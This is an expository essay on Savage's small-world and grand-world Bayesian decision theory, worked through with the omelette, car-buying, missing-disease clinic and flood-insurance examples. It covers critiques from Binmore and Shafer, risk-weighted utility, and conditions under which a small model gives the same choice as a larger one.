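# Small-world and grand-world Bayesian reasoning: when an agent should enlarge its model and when it should ask a person

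## What a small world and a grand world are

Bayesian decision theory sets out how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when the result depends on facts it does not know. The agent lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, puts a value on each possible result, and takes the option that does best on average. No agent can list everything, so it works with a *small world*, the restricted set of states, options and outcomes that it represents for one decision. The *grand world* is the ideal, complete set of states and outcomes that every small world simplifies. Both terms come from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954) by the American statistician Leonard Savage.

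The simplification is usually harmless. When it does cause harm, the agent may not notice, because its calculations use only what it included in the model. So it needs a way to tell when to enlarge its model and when to ask a person instead.

### Deciding about an egg

Savage built his theory from three notions. A *state* describes the world in every respect relevant to the decision. An *act*, or option, is something the agent can do, and a *consequence*, or outcome, is anything that may happen to the agent as a result.

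His example is an omelette. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish the cooking. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl. It may be rotten, and you must either use it or waste it.

| Option | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
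| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | five-egg omelette |

Formally, an option is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, and its row of the table lists those outcomes. No row is best in both columns, so the table alone doesn't settle the choice. In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2017) explain the choice by how likely the cook thinks the egg is to be good and how much each nuisance matters. A cook who is nearly sure the egg is good and hates washing up will break it into the bowl. One who doesn't mind washing a saucer will inspect the egg first, and one who doesn't mind wasting an egg may throw it out.

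A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum, over all states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome there. The lecture notes *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* put numbers on two of the rows. The egg is good with probability 0.8. Using the bowl is worth 5 if the egg is good and −1 if it is rotten, while using a separate dish is worth 4 if the egg is good and 3 if it is rotten. The two options have the same expected utility, since 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 3.8 for the bowl and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8 for the separate dish. If the probability of a good egg is 0.9 instead, the bowl has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 3.9.

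The probabilities an agent holds before it sees some evidence are its *prior*, and the updated probabilities are its *posterior*. In an example from Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, your prior for your friend Jan's politics is 3/12 for liberal, 2/12 for centrist and 7/12 for conservative. You then learn that Jan is not a conservative. The probability of conservative drops to zero and the other two keep their ratio of three to two, so your posterior is 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist.

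Evidence is rarely so clean. Usually it is merely more probable under some hypotheses than under others. The probability of the evidence given a hypothesis is the *likelihood* of that hypothesis, and Bayes' rule combines it with the prior:

posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood of H) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses on the list)

The division makes the posteriors add up to one, so all of the probability always goes to the listed hypotheses, even if every one of them fits the evidence badly.

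### Two proverbs

The decision about the omelette has no natural boundary. If the rotten egg ruins it, you will need another breakfast, and your options will depend on the shops, your money and your plans for the morning. Formally, Savage treats a chain of decisions as one decision, the choice of a plan that covers every contingency. He sums up this attitude with the proverb "look before you leap" and contrasts it with another, "you can cross that bridge when you come to it".

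Taken to its limit, looking before you leap means choosing, now and once, a policy for the rest of your life, in full detail and in the light of every unknown state of the world. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could come near to carrying it out. We cannot even plan a picnic that way. (Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, attaches the phrase to any use of Savage's theory outside a small world. Savage himself aimed it at planning everything in advance.)

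He keeps the "look before you leap" principle anyway, and uses the other proverb to make it workable. He takes crossing bridges as you come to them to mean confining your attention to a world small enough that you can look before you leap within it. He can't say how to choose that world. He thinks the choice is a matter of judgment and experience, for which nobody can state complete and sharply defined general principles.

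Savage grants that, in principle, using the larger of two worlds does no harm, and he considers the largest he can think of, the entire past, present and future history of the universe. His main objection is that this idea is vague, probably incurably so. A modest world made for the occasion is also simpler to handle. The grand world is therefore a standard for judging small worlds, and nobody writes it down. In *The Bounded Bayesian*, a 1992 paper that went online two decades later, the systems engineer Kathryn Laskey (2013) assumes only that there is some larger model the agent would prefer to its present one if it could compute it. The agent need not have any beliefs about the grand world.

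### Three ways of being small

A model can be small because its states are too coarse. Suppose any of a dozen eggs may be rotten, and the cook cares only about the one brown egg among them. "The brown egg is rotten" is then a complete state of the cook's world. Savage points out that in the world of the whole dozen, it corresponds to a set of 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs. The cook's state covers all of them and ignores their differences. Splitting states fixes this. For example, a cook who isn't sure whether one bad egg spoils a six-egg omelette can replace the two states in the table with four.

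A model can also leave a hypothesis off its list altogether, and splitting will not fix that. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, bring out the difference with a tenant who is wondering whether to buy a flat. At first the tenant considers two states: the present flat will be available at a higher rent, or at the same or a lower one. Then comes talk of a rise in interest rates, which would matter to a buyer. The tenant can divide the old possibilities according to what interest rates do, and Steele and Stefánsson call this *refinement*. The thought that the landlord might sell is another matter. In that case the flat is not available at any rent, so the new possibility lies inside neither of the old states. They call this change *expansion*. (In what follows, "model expansion" is broader and covers any addition to the working model, including finer states.)

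Refinement divides probability that the agent has already assigned, whereas expansion adds new states when the old ones already hold all the probability. If Pettigrew's observer of Jan acquires the concept "leftist", Bayes' rule does not supply a probability for "Jan is a leftist", because the prior never covered that proposition. The introductory text *Decision Theory* requires the states of a decision table to cover every possibility, and an agent with a missing hypothesis breaks that requirement without knowing it.

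*Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 2013), a 1991 paper later put online, had described the two faults as two operations on a larger model. A modeller sums over variables of no direct interest and conditions on background assumptions that seem probable, which means treating the alternatives as impossible. If the summing is done correctly, the probabilities for the remaining variables are correct, though the model may have too little detail to support a good choice. Conditioning gives correct probabilities only while the assumptions hold. Laskey's example of a failed assumption is a medical system that confidently misdiagnoses a patient because the patient's disease is not in its model.

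Finally, the options and outcomes may be incomplete. Savage concedes that his table has too few options for anyone thinking about the rest of breakfast, and that "break into bowl" should become several options, including "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Steele and Stefánsson give another example, based on Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist must decide whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, or to keep uprooting the plant by hand. Her table omits the option of using a targeted chemical and the outcome in which the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. In the real case, the moth did clear the cactus.

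A model can describe outcomes too coarsely as well as omit them. For example, the outcome "no omelette" doesn't distinguish a full fridge from an empty one. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* concludes that where outcomes are too coarse, so are the states. Drechsler's doctoral thesis, *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* (2012), calls it "option uncertainty" when the agent cannot attach a single outcome to each state, and "state space uncertainty" when the list of states is not exhaustive. She argues that neither fits within Savage's small-world framework.

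### A clinic with a missing disease

The following example is constructed. Its numbers make for easy arithmetic and describe no real illness.

A clinic's diagnostic program uses a working model, which is a small world together with the probabilities and utilities the agent uses in it. The model contains two diseases, A and B, each with a prior probability of 0.5. It also contains two tests that are independent given the disease, meaning that once we know which disease the patient has, the result of one test carries no information about the other. Test 1 is positive with probability 0.95 under A and 0.05 under B. Test 2 is positive with probability 0.05 under A and 0.95 under B. The right treatment has a loss of 0 and the wrong one a loss of 10. Loss is utility with its sign reversed, so the program looks for the treatment with the smallest expected loss.

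| Test result | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of B | Posterior of A | Posterior of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only test 1 positive | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Only test 2 positive | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| Both positive | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither positive | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The probability that a patient tests positive on test 1 and negative on test 2 is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 under A and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 under B. The priors are equal and cancel, so after this result the posterior probability of A is 0.9025 ÷ 0.905, or about 0.997. The expected loss is about 0.03 from treating for A and about 9.97 from treating for B, so within the model treating for A is clearly better.

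When both tests are positive, each disease has a likelihood of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the posterior is an even split and either treatment has an expected loss of 5. The program would produce the same figures for an untested patient. Two positive results are rare under both A and B, which could serve as a warning, but the posterior doesn't show this because the equal likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule.

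The model omits a third disease, C, which has a true prior probability of 0.02. A patient with C tests positive on both tests with probability 0.9 and on test 1 alone with probability 0.05. Treating C as if it were A or B has a loss of 100. The clinic's priors are reasonable, since A and B are equally common among patients who do not have C. But because C is missing from the list of hypotheses, the program also has no treatment for C among its options and no loss larger than 10 among its outcomes.

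Suppose a patient arrives with both tests positive. The program has four moves:

- It can act on the working model, which here means picking A or B by the toss of a coin.
- It can wait for more data, for instance from a further test.
- It can expand the model by adding states, hypotheses, options or outcomes.
- It can ask a person. This may be a clarification question, after which the program still decides, or deferral, in which the person takes over the decision.

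Savage writes of "deferring a decision" until an observation comes in, which is what waiting means here. A program that cannot expand its model may still be able to ask a person. Laskey points out in *Conflict and Surprise* that a system that cannot revise its model can at least alert the user that the model may be inadequate.

The working model can properly evaluate only some of these moves. "Order a test, then treat according to the result" is one more option in the small world. A perfect test between A and B would cut the expected loss from 5 to 0, so according to the model, no further test can be worth more than 5. But the model assigns C zero probability, so the calculated gain from adding C is zero, as is the calculated gain from asking a specialist whether some third disease is going round. The program therefore cannot use the model to decide whether to expand it.

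In *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds*, Laskey and Lehner (1994) therefore treat building and revising small worlds as a separate, higher-level decision problem. Researchers in the early 1990s often used rules of thumb at that higher level and applied decision theory only within the small world. In *The Bounded Bayesian*, Laskey objects that this leaves the higher level without a theory. Her second objection applies even to the omelette example. The formal arguments for maximising expected utility assume an agent whose preferences are coherent over the grand world, and it is not obvious why they should apply in a small one.

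## How Savage builds a small world, and whether his theory reaches further

In section 5.5 of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage asks when a small world is good enough to rely on. He tells casual readers they can skip the section but thinks it important for anyone who wants to criticise the book. 園 (2000), in *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)*, reprints the section in English with a commentary in Japanese.

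Savage starts from the single choice of a policy for a whole life, which he admits is an extreme idealisation. He says he discusses this grand decision "tongue in cheek", but also that any realism in his theory depends on it. People split the grand decision into everyday ones, and the theory is realistic only if some of these work like the grand decision on a smaller scale.

### Jones buys a car

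Savage's example is a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. On the simplest analysis, Jones is choosing among three certain outcomes and takes the one he likes best.

In fact, Jones doesn't know how much he will enjoy any of them. The convertible is more fragile, which is worth putting up with only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country. He will need the cash if someone in his family falls ill, but he will be glad to have put it into a car if there is heavy inflation. So in the grand world, owning the convertible is strictly an act rather than an outcome, because its final outcome depends on the state. Savage doubts that anyone can even come close to describing a final outcome.

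He then gives Jones a choice of lottery tickets. Each ticket will win Jones nothing, the sedan, the convertible or a thousand dollars. The small world of this decision has three parts:

- A small-world state specifies which prize goes with each ticket. It is a set of grand-world states, or a *cell*. The cells form a *partition* of the grand world, which means that every grand-world state lies in exactly one cell.
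- A small-world outcome is one of the four prizes, and therefore a grand-world act.
- A small-world option, such as a ticket, assigns a prize to each cell.

The true state of the grand world lies in one cell, and that cell determines which prize a ticket wins. The prize and the true state together determine what becomes of Jones. Every ticket therefore corresponds to one grand-world act. Savage stipulates that Jones prefers one ticket to another exactly when he prefers the first ticket's grand-world act to the second's.

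Even this leaves something out, because a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases. Savage replaces that opportunity with the best act it makes available, which he thinks is good enough for a first attempt.

The clinic's diagnostic program has two states, disease A and disease B. A patient with disease C is in neither, so the states do not form a partition, and the program doesn't have a small world in this sense. Savage's construction covers models that are too coarse, but not models with a missing hypothesis. He shows that a model can go wrong even if its states include every possibility.

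### Two conditions for a microcosm

Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if it satisfies his seven axioms and also agrees with the grand world in two respects:

- The probability of every small-world event equals the grand-world probability of that event.
- The utility of every prize equals its expected utility in the grand world, averaged over everything that may happen to Jones once he has the prize.

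A *pseudo-microcosm* satisfies Savage's axioms but need not agree with the grand world. In his theory, an agent's probabilities and utilities are whatever numbers account for the agent's preferences, and the axioms guarantee that such numbers exist. So in a pseudo-microcosm some numbers always account for Jones's choices among tickets, but they may not be the right ones.

Three of the axioms hold because Jones's preferences among tickets come from the grand world and the number of prizes is finite. The others can fail. One requires Jones to rank the prizes the same way whichever event occurs, unless the event leaves him indifferent among all of them. If one cell contains the warm holiday and another does not, he may prefer the convertible in the first and the sedan in the second, which violates the axiom. Another requires that Jones's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize.

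Savage can then write down the probabilities that a pseudo-microcosm leads to. Let g and h be two prizes, with h the better one. The probability of an event B, as inferred from Jones's bets, is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g given B) ÷ E(h − g)

Here P(B) is the grand-world probability of B, and E(h − g) is the expected advantage of h over g. The formula gives B a probability higher than P(B) when winning the better prize matters more than usual in B.

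Savage shows that in every pseudo-microcosm, the grand-world expected utilities of the prizes can serve as their small-world utilities. Only the small-world probabilities can be wrong, and they match the grand-world probabilities if and only if the expected advantage of one prize over another is the same given every event with positive probability.

### A probability of one half that looks like two thirds

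In a constructed example, Jones's firm has a 1/2 probability of moving out of town, and a car is worth twice as much to him if the firm moves.

| Prize | Value if the firm moves | Value if it stays | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sedan | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Convertible | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Every difference between two prizes is twice as large if the firm moves. With the sedan and nothing as the two prizes, Savage's formula gives the move a probability of 1/2 × 4 ÷ 3 = 2/3. With the convertible and the sedan, the probability is the same, 1/2 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3.

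An observer would get this figure from Jones's bets. A ticket that wins the sedan if the firm moves is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2 to Jones. A ticket that wins the sedan if a fair die shows any number from one to four is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, since the die has nothing to do with the firm. Jones is therefore indifferent between the tickets, and an observer who assumes that the sedan has a single fixed value will conclude that he assigns probability 2/3 to the move. Jones would conclude the same if he inferred his own beliefs from his bets in this way.

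This does no harm as long as he is only choosing among the tickets. A ticket that wins the sedan if the firm moves and the convertible if it stays has a true value of 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 3 = 3.5. The small-world calculation gives 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 4.5, which is also 3.5. The inflated probability exactly offsets the small world's use of one value per prize.

Jones can choose wrongly if he gets his probability from somewhere else. Suppose he looks up how often firms like his move, finds that about half do, and uses 1/2 with the expected utilities in the last column. He has to choose between a ticket that wins the sedan if the firm moves and a ticket that wins the convertible if it stays. He values the first at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and the second at 1/2 × 4.5 = 2.25, so he takes the second. Their true values are 2 and 1.5, so he chose the worse ticket even though every number he used was correct. A program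 that takes its probabilities from records and its utilities from a questionnaire can make the same mistake.

### Why Jones cannot find the error from inside

Two descriptions of Jones fit everything he does. In one, he gives the move a probability of 1/2 and values cars twice as much if it happens. In the other, he gives it a probability of 2/3 and values cars the same whether or not it happens. Both descriptions assign the same value to every ticket, so his choices among tickets can't show which is right, and his preferences satisfy the axioms either way. To find out, he would need to know what a sedan is worth to him in each cell, but the small world has only one value per prize.

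Savage himself writes that his condition for a microcosm seems impossible to verify without taking the grand world "much too seriously". Bets for two prizes of different value would be enough to give the right probabilities, if each prize were worth the same in every state of the grand world. But Jones has to think about the grand world to recognise such a prize, as Savage reluctantly accepted after a conversation with Francesco Brambilla.

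In some cases the condition clearly holds. If someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, the number drawn has no bearing on what a car is worth to Jones, so his bets on the draw give the right probabilities. Savage wanted to define this kind of independence simply in terms of preferences, but could not.

Savage felt that the chance of being taken in by a false microcosm was remote, but he called his failure to find a usable test "ground for caution". He is probably right about the chance for many decisions. A false microcosm can satisfy the axioms only if an event multiplies all the differences in value between prizes by the same factor, which would be a coincidence with a varied set of prizes. If the prizes are all small sums of money, though, we should expect it. For example, someone who bets on whether their employer will go bankrupt will find every dollar more useful if it does.

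Adding a different kind of prize therefore provides a partial check. Suppose Jones can also win a dinner that he would enjoy equally whether the firm moves or stays. He treats the move as having probability 1/2 when he bets for dinners and 2/3 when he bets for cars. His bets now break the axiom that the choice of prize should not matter, and he can notice this without knowing which prize's value depends on the move. If the two probabilities had matched, that would have proved little, because the dinner might also have been worth twice as much to him after a move.

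### Why the axioms need infinitely many states

Strictly speaking, the two cells in this example are too few for Savage's theory. One of his axioms says that if one event is less probable than another, we can divide the world into finitely many events, each so improbable that adding any one of them to the less probable event still leaves it less probable than the other. This requires infinitely many small-world states. Without an assumption like this, preferences usually limit the probabilities but don't determine them exactly. Gaifman and Liu point out that this is true of the omelette example, which has only two states.

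The usual way to get very improbable events is to toss a coin many times. Since n tosses have 2<sup>n</sup> possible results, Savage chooses the coin and the number of tosses so that each result is improbable enough. He thinks we can enlarge almost any small world into a pseudo-microcosm this way without too much difficulty. But the tosses do not correct Jones's error, because they only let an observer measure the wrong probability more exactly, as the die did above.

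Savage's own example of such an error has infinitely many states from the start. The grand world is a unit square, in which the probability of a region is its area. The small-world states are the vertical lines of the square. Each prize is either nothing or a multiple of a quantity h, which may vary from point to point. If h is 2 in the left half of the square and 1 in the right half, the left half has a probability of 1/2, but the probability inferred from bets on it is 2/3.

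Gaifman and Liu show that Savage assumed more than he needed. Their proof works with a set of events that can be listed in an infinite sequence, whereas his requires a set too large to list that way. Savage also assumes that every outcome has a constant option, one that leads to that outcome in every state. For the cook, this includes a way of making a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* raises a similar objection, that Savage's framework forces agents to rank acts that are clearly impossible. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant options of different value are enough if every option has a finite number of outcomes. This makes the theory much more believable, but it doesn't help Jones, because he was unable to identify two constant prizes.

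### Does the theory apply only in small worlds?

Binmore thinks that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds and that modern Bayesians have forgotten why. Savage's axioms require only that decisions be consistent with one another, and consistency is not the only thing that matters. Physicists, for example, know that quantum theory and relativity are inconsistent where they overlap, but they keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own field.

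On Binmore's reading, Savage cared so much about consistency because he used it to test gut feelings. When the French economist Maurice Allais showed Savage that his answers to two questions about gambles were inconsistent, Savage changed his answers. Binmore calls this kind of revision "massaging" one's beliefs. To do it properly, a person has to consider in advance how they would respond to every piece of evidence they might receive, which is possible only if the world is small enough. In science, we can't even guess what states future theories will need. Newton, for example, couldn't have been expected to consider whether speeds close to that of light add up in the usual way.

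Binmore argues from this that an agent need not always follow Bayes' rule. If something happens whose implications the agent never explored, the agent would be foolish not to think again, and may end up ranking the remaining possibilities differently. This argument seems right. The case for Bayes' rule assumes that the agent has already thought through the evidence, but the clinic's program has a model that leaves out disease C. The argument does not show how to revise the probabilities in such a case. Binmore rejects only the claim that Bayesian theory is the one rational way to decide in all circumstances. He does not object to a prior if similar priors have worked well in similar situations, and he considers the theory at least as good a modelling tool as any other.

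*Making decisions in large worlds* is less convincing as an account of what Savage meant. According to the paper, Savage developed Bayesian decision theory for small worlds in the first half of his book, then tried to develop other ideas for large worlds in the second half, by most accounts without success. But in section 5.5, which is in the first half, Savage applies the theory to the grand world first, and accepts a small world if its probabilities and utilities match those of the grand world. He thought the theory applied to the grand world even though nobody could carry out the calculation.

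Part of the disagreement is about what "small world" means. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if you can always "look before you leap". In section 5.5, a world is small only in relation to a larger one, and it may still be far too complicated for anyone to work through.

Savage remarked that we cannot play chess by looking before we leap. His son quotes this in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) and takes it to mean that the theory gives optimal choices only when you can list every situation you may face, along with its probability. But the rules of chess determine every position that can arise, so the difficulty is that there is too much to calculate. The remark is also awkward for Binmore, who says that a game is a small world in Savage's sense almost by definition. An agent can therefore fail in a large world either because it hasn't thought of some possibilities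 or because the problem requires too much calculation, and a faster computer helps only with the calculation.

Economists are still trying to extend the theory to decisions that nobody can model completely. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can fully and accurately describe. As the title suggests, he uses trees that stop short and relies on subjective evaluations. Savage does much the same when he lets Jones put a single value on a sedan without tracing everything that might happen to its owner.

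### Small worlds as arguments by analogy

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, doubts whether there is a settled grand world for a small one to agree with. He holds that people construct probabilities, preferences and small worlds when they analyse a decision. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, comparing the decision with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The comparison may or may not be convincing, and in some cases a different kind of argument is better.

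*Two Theories of Probability* uses an old house to illustrate evidence that is hard to fit into one game of chance. The evidence about the house's history includes signs that an inside partition was once the outside wall, an elderly neighbour's hesitant memory, and the character of a small quarry. Each comes from a different "small world" of experience. In *Probability judgement*, a talk given thirty years after his paper on Savage, Shafer (2016) still describes probability judgement as argument by analogy.

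The description fits Jones's case well. The observer compared the firm's move to a die landing on one to four. That comparison works well for choosing among tickets that win cars, but poorly for estimating how often firms move. Savage could accept this much, because a microcosm is a small world whose analogy with the grand world is exact.

Savage could not accept that there may be no grand-world probabilities for a small-world model to match exactly. He says himself that the grand-world probabilities in section 5.5 describe Jones's own attitude to the grand world. If Jones has no such attitude until he builds a model, then the conditions for a microcosm require comparing his model with something that doesn't exist.

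Shafer supports his view with experiments in which people violate Savage's axioms. Many theorists consider the experiments irrelevant because the axioms are about how people should choose. Shafer replies that Savage's argument for the axioms relies on factual assumptions that the experiments have refuted. This is a good reason to doubt that people already have a complete set of preferences, but less of a reason to stop using expected utility, because an agent can construct consistent preferences and then act on them. We can also keep a modest form of Savage's conditions if we replace the grand world with Laskey's standard, a larger model that the agent would rather use if it could. For example, Jones can compare his small world with a model that includes what a car is worth after a move, even if neither model is complete.

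### Whether other theories do better

If Bayesian theory has trouble outside small worlds, we may need another method there. Johnson and colleagues, in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, propose that people facing "radical uncertainty" use narratives to make sense of their situation, imagine what may happen and see how they feel about it. In a commentary, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer agrees that Bayesian methods are made for small worlds, and recommends simple rules of thumb as well as narratives outside them.

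Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, objects that critics of probabilistic theories use a double standard. They fault those theories for failing in grand-world problems, then praise their own theory for how it handles small-world problems. If we hold both to the same standard, it is much less clear which is better.

This is a convincing reply to that comparison. Someone who decides by telling a story about the future also leaves most of the future out, and may not notice what is missing. In another commentary in the same discussion, Ford and Kay observe that many rivals to Savage's theory, including more psychological ones, also assume that every possible outcome can be listed.

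Greco's point does not make probabilistic theories any better in the grand world. It also does not affect Binmore's main claim, because Binmore can deny that Bayesian theory is always the rational way to decide without offering a theory that is.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes a more ambitious reply in the same discussion. He distinguishes uncertainty about hidden states, about a model's parameters, and about which model is right, and takes radical uncertainty to be the last of these. Bayesian methods can compare models too, for example by starting with a model that has too many parts and removing the ones the data do not support. This helps only if the starting model contains the part we need. The clinic could use it to drop disease C from a list of three diseases, but not to discover C if the list contained only the other two.

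### Theories that depend on the level of detail

Every decision theory may have the small-world problem, but it is worse for some than for others. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, show this for *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed to make sense of people who avoid risk.

The theory is meant to handle choices like the ones Allais put to Savage. In the first choice, option A is a million dollars for certain, and option B gives a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people prefer A. In the second choice, option C gives a 10% chance of five million and option D an 11% chance of one million, with nothing otherwise. Most people prefer C. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences consistent with maximizing expected utility, because both choices involve the same trade, an extra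 1% risk of getting nothing in exchange for a 10% chance of five million instead of one.

Buchak's theory allows both preferences. An agent evaluates an option by starting with the utility of its worst outcome. The agent then moves up through the better outcomes one at a time, and at each step adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², possible gains count for less and the agent avoids risk. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million, A comes to 1 and B to 0.9901, while C comes to 0.02 and D to 0.0121, so the agent has the usual preferences for A over B and C over D.

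But the value of an option now depends on how finely we describe its outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg consider a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, of utility 0, 1 and 2. Its risk-weighted value is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If we treat the two worse outcomes as one, that combined outcome is an even chance of 0 or 1, with a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The gamble then has a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, so its value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Ordinary expected utility is 1 in both cases. Thoma and Weisberg call this property *partition invariance*, and the risk-weighted theory lacks it.

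Buchak accepts this and says that her theory is for final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. Thoma and Weisberg reply that the certain million is then no longer certain, because a person with a million dollars can still fall ill or lose it in a lawsuit. They represent this by spreading the utility of each prize along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the same r, A now has a value of 0.887 and B 0.900, while C is still better than D. The theory now ranks the gambles the same way as expected utility, so it no longer explains the preference it was supposed to explain.

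They try to get it back. Using other powers of p for r does not work at this standard deviation, because the agent comes to prefer D to C before A to B. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 and raising the power to 2.05 does work, but the agent must then be almost completely certain that life with the million will turn out better than the agent would have expected life without it to be. Even r(p) = p² is extreme, since it leads an agent whose utility is proportional to money to refuse an even bet of losing $100 or winning $299.

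The gamble worth 5/9 or 4/9 is a counterexample that anyone can check, so the conclusion about partitions is secure. The conclusion about Allais is more tentative, because it depends on the bell curves and on the kinds of function Thoma and Weisberg tried. They allow that a more realistic model might do better.

If agents decide how much detail matters, Buchak's theory could give the same person different advice about the same gamble, depending on whether they had considered the interest on a million dollars. Even if a limited agent has to simplify, it should do so with ordinary expected utility. Buchak notes that, under plausible assumptions, her theory and expected utility recommend nearly the same choices in the grand world. Expected utility doesn't change when we describe outcomes more coarsely, so applying it to a small world comes closer to her theory's grand-world advice than applying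 her theory to that small world does.

But the advantage of expected utility depends on which formula we use. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, points out that Savage's formula is not partition invariant. It is sure to be right only when the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's formula is partition invariant. For each cell, it multiplies the probability of the cell given the option by the value of having that option in that cell, then adds up the results. For Jones's ticket, which wins the sedan if the firm moves, Jeffrey's formula uses the value of a sedan after a move, which is 4, and gives 1/2 × 4 = 2. Savage's formula, with the true probability and the average value of a sedan, gave 1.5. Joyce thinks any reasonable theory must be partition invariant, because the decisions people face are small-world ones. He made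 the same objection to David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, in which agents weigh what their acts are likely to cause. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, proposes a variant intended to meet that objection.

Jeffrey's formula still needs the right averages. Suppose the clinic closes the gap in its list by replacing "disease B" with "not disease A", which also includes the patients with C. Out of every 100 patients, 49 have B and 2 have C. The average loss from treating one of these 51 for A is (49 × 10 + 2 × 100) ÷ 51, or about 13.5, but the program uses 10. The average rises further when both tests are positive, because C is then more probable. The program could keep its two states and still calculate correctly only if someone who knew about C supplied the losses.

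## When a small model gives the same choice as a larger one

A small model can lead to the right choice even when its probabilities are wrong. Jones could pick the best of his tickets using a pseudo-microcosm that gave his firm's move a probability of 2/3 instead of the correct 1/2. An agent that only needs to choose well therefore doesn't need a microcosm, but it does need a model whose best option would still be best if the omitted details were added.

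*Bounded rationality and small worlds* (Grant and Quiggin, 2008) gives conditions that guarantee a small model leads to the same choice as a larger one. It describes the world with a list of yes-or-no propositions. Nature settles some of them, such as whether a hurricane hits Galveston, and the agent settles others, such as whether to insure a house in Houston. An agent with limited awareness considers only some propositions of each kind.

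### Two conditions on what the agent leaves out

Let V be the utility of the part of the outcome that the agent considers, W the utility of the rest, and U the utility of the whole. Grant and Quiggin's conditions are:

- *Multiplicatively separable utility*: U = V + W + kVW, where k is a constant and both 1 + kV and 1 + kW are always positive. V depends only on the events and options the agent considers, and W only on the ones it doesn't.
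- *Belief independence*: the events the agent considers are statistically independent of the ones it doesn't.

If k is zero, then U = V + W, and separability is enough for the small model to give the same choice as the larger one, even without independence. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the parts are correlated. The options the agent considers affect only V, so the option with the highest expected V also has the highest expected U.

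In a constructed example, a homeowner has a wealth of 100 and cares only about her expected wealth. A flood that would cost her 50 has a probability of 0.1, and full insurance costs 8. She declines the insurance because the expected flood damage is 5. But she has overlooked that she will lose her job, at a cost of 40, if and only if the flood comes. The possible job loss lowers her expected wealth by 4 whether or not she insures, so declining is still better by 3.

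If k is not zero, the formula for U can be rewritten as a product:

1 + kU = (1 + kV) × (1 + kW)

The expected value of a product is the product of the expected values if the factors are independent, which is why the proof now needs the second condition. The options the agent considers change only the factor with V in it. The other factor is positive, so it rescales every option's figure equally and leaves their order unchanged. (If k is negative, the best option is the one with the smallest product, and the argument is otherwise the same.)

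Grant and Quiggin's example is a person with *constant absolute risk aversion*, who would accept or refuse a given gamble no matter how rich she was. Her utility for an amount of money c is 1 − e<sup>−αc</sup>, where α measures how much she dislikes risk. Adding two amounts multiplies the exponentials, so the utility is separable with k = −1. For the homeowner with α = 0.01, the best option is the one with the lowest expected value of e<sup>0.01 × total loss</sup>:

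| What the model includes | Insure | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Flood only | 1.083 | 1.065 |
| Flood, and an independent 10% risk of losing 40 | 1.137 | 1.117 |
| Flood, and a loss of 40 that comes exactly with it | 1.137 | 1.146 |

The independent risk multiplies both figures by 1.049, so she still declines. If the job loss comes with the flood, she should insure, even though her utility is separable.

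### The same house with logarithmic utility

Many economic models use the logarithm of wealth as the utility, which makes people more cautious as they get poorer. With this utility and a model that includes only the flood, the homeowner compares

- insuring: ln 92 = 4.522
- declining: 0.9 × ln 100 + 0.1 × ln 50 = 4.536

and declines. If she adds the job loss that comes with the flood, she compares

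- insuring: 0.9 × ln 92 + 0.1 × ln 52 = 4.465
- declining: 0.9 × ln 100 + 0.1 × ln 10 = 4.375

and insures. The small model contained no error about floods or premiums. It failed because a flood would now leave her with 10 instead of 50, and the last few units of wealth matter most.

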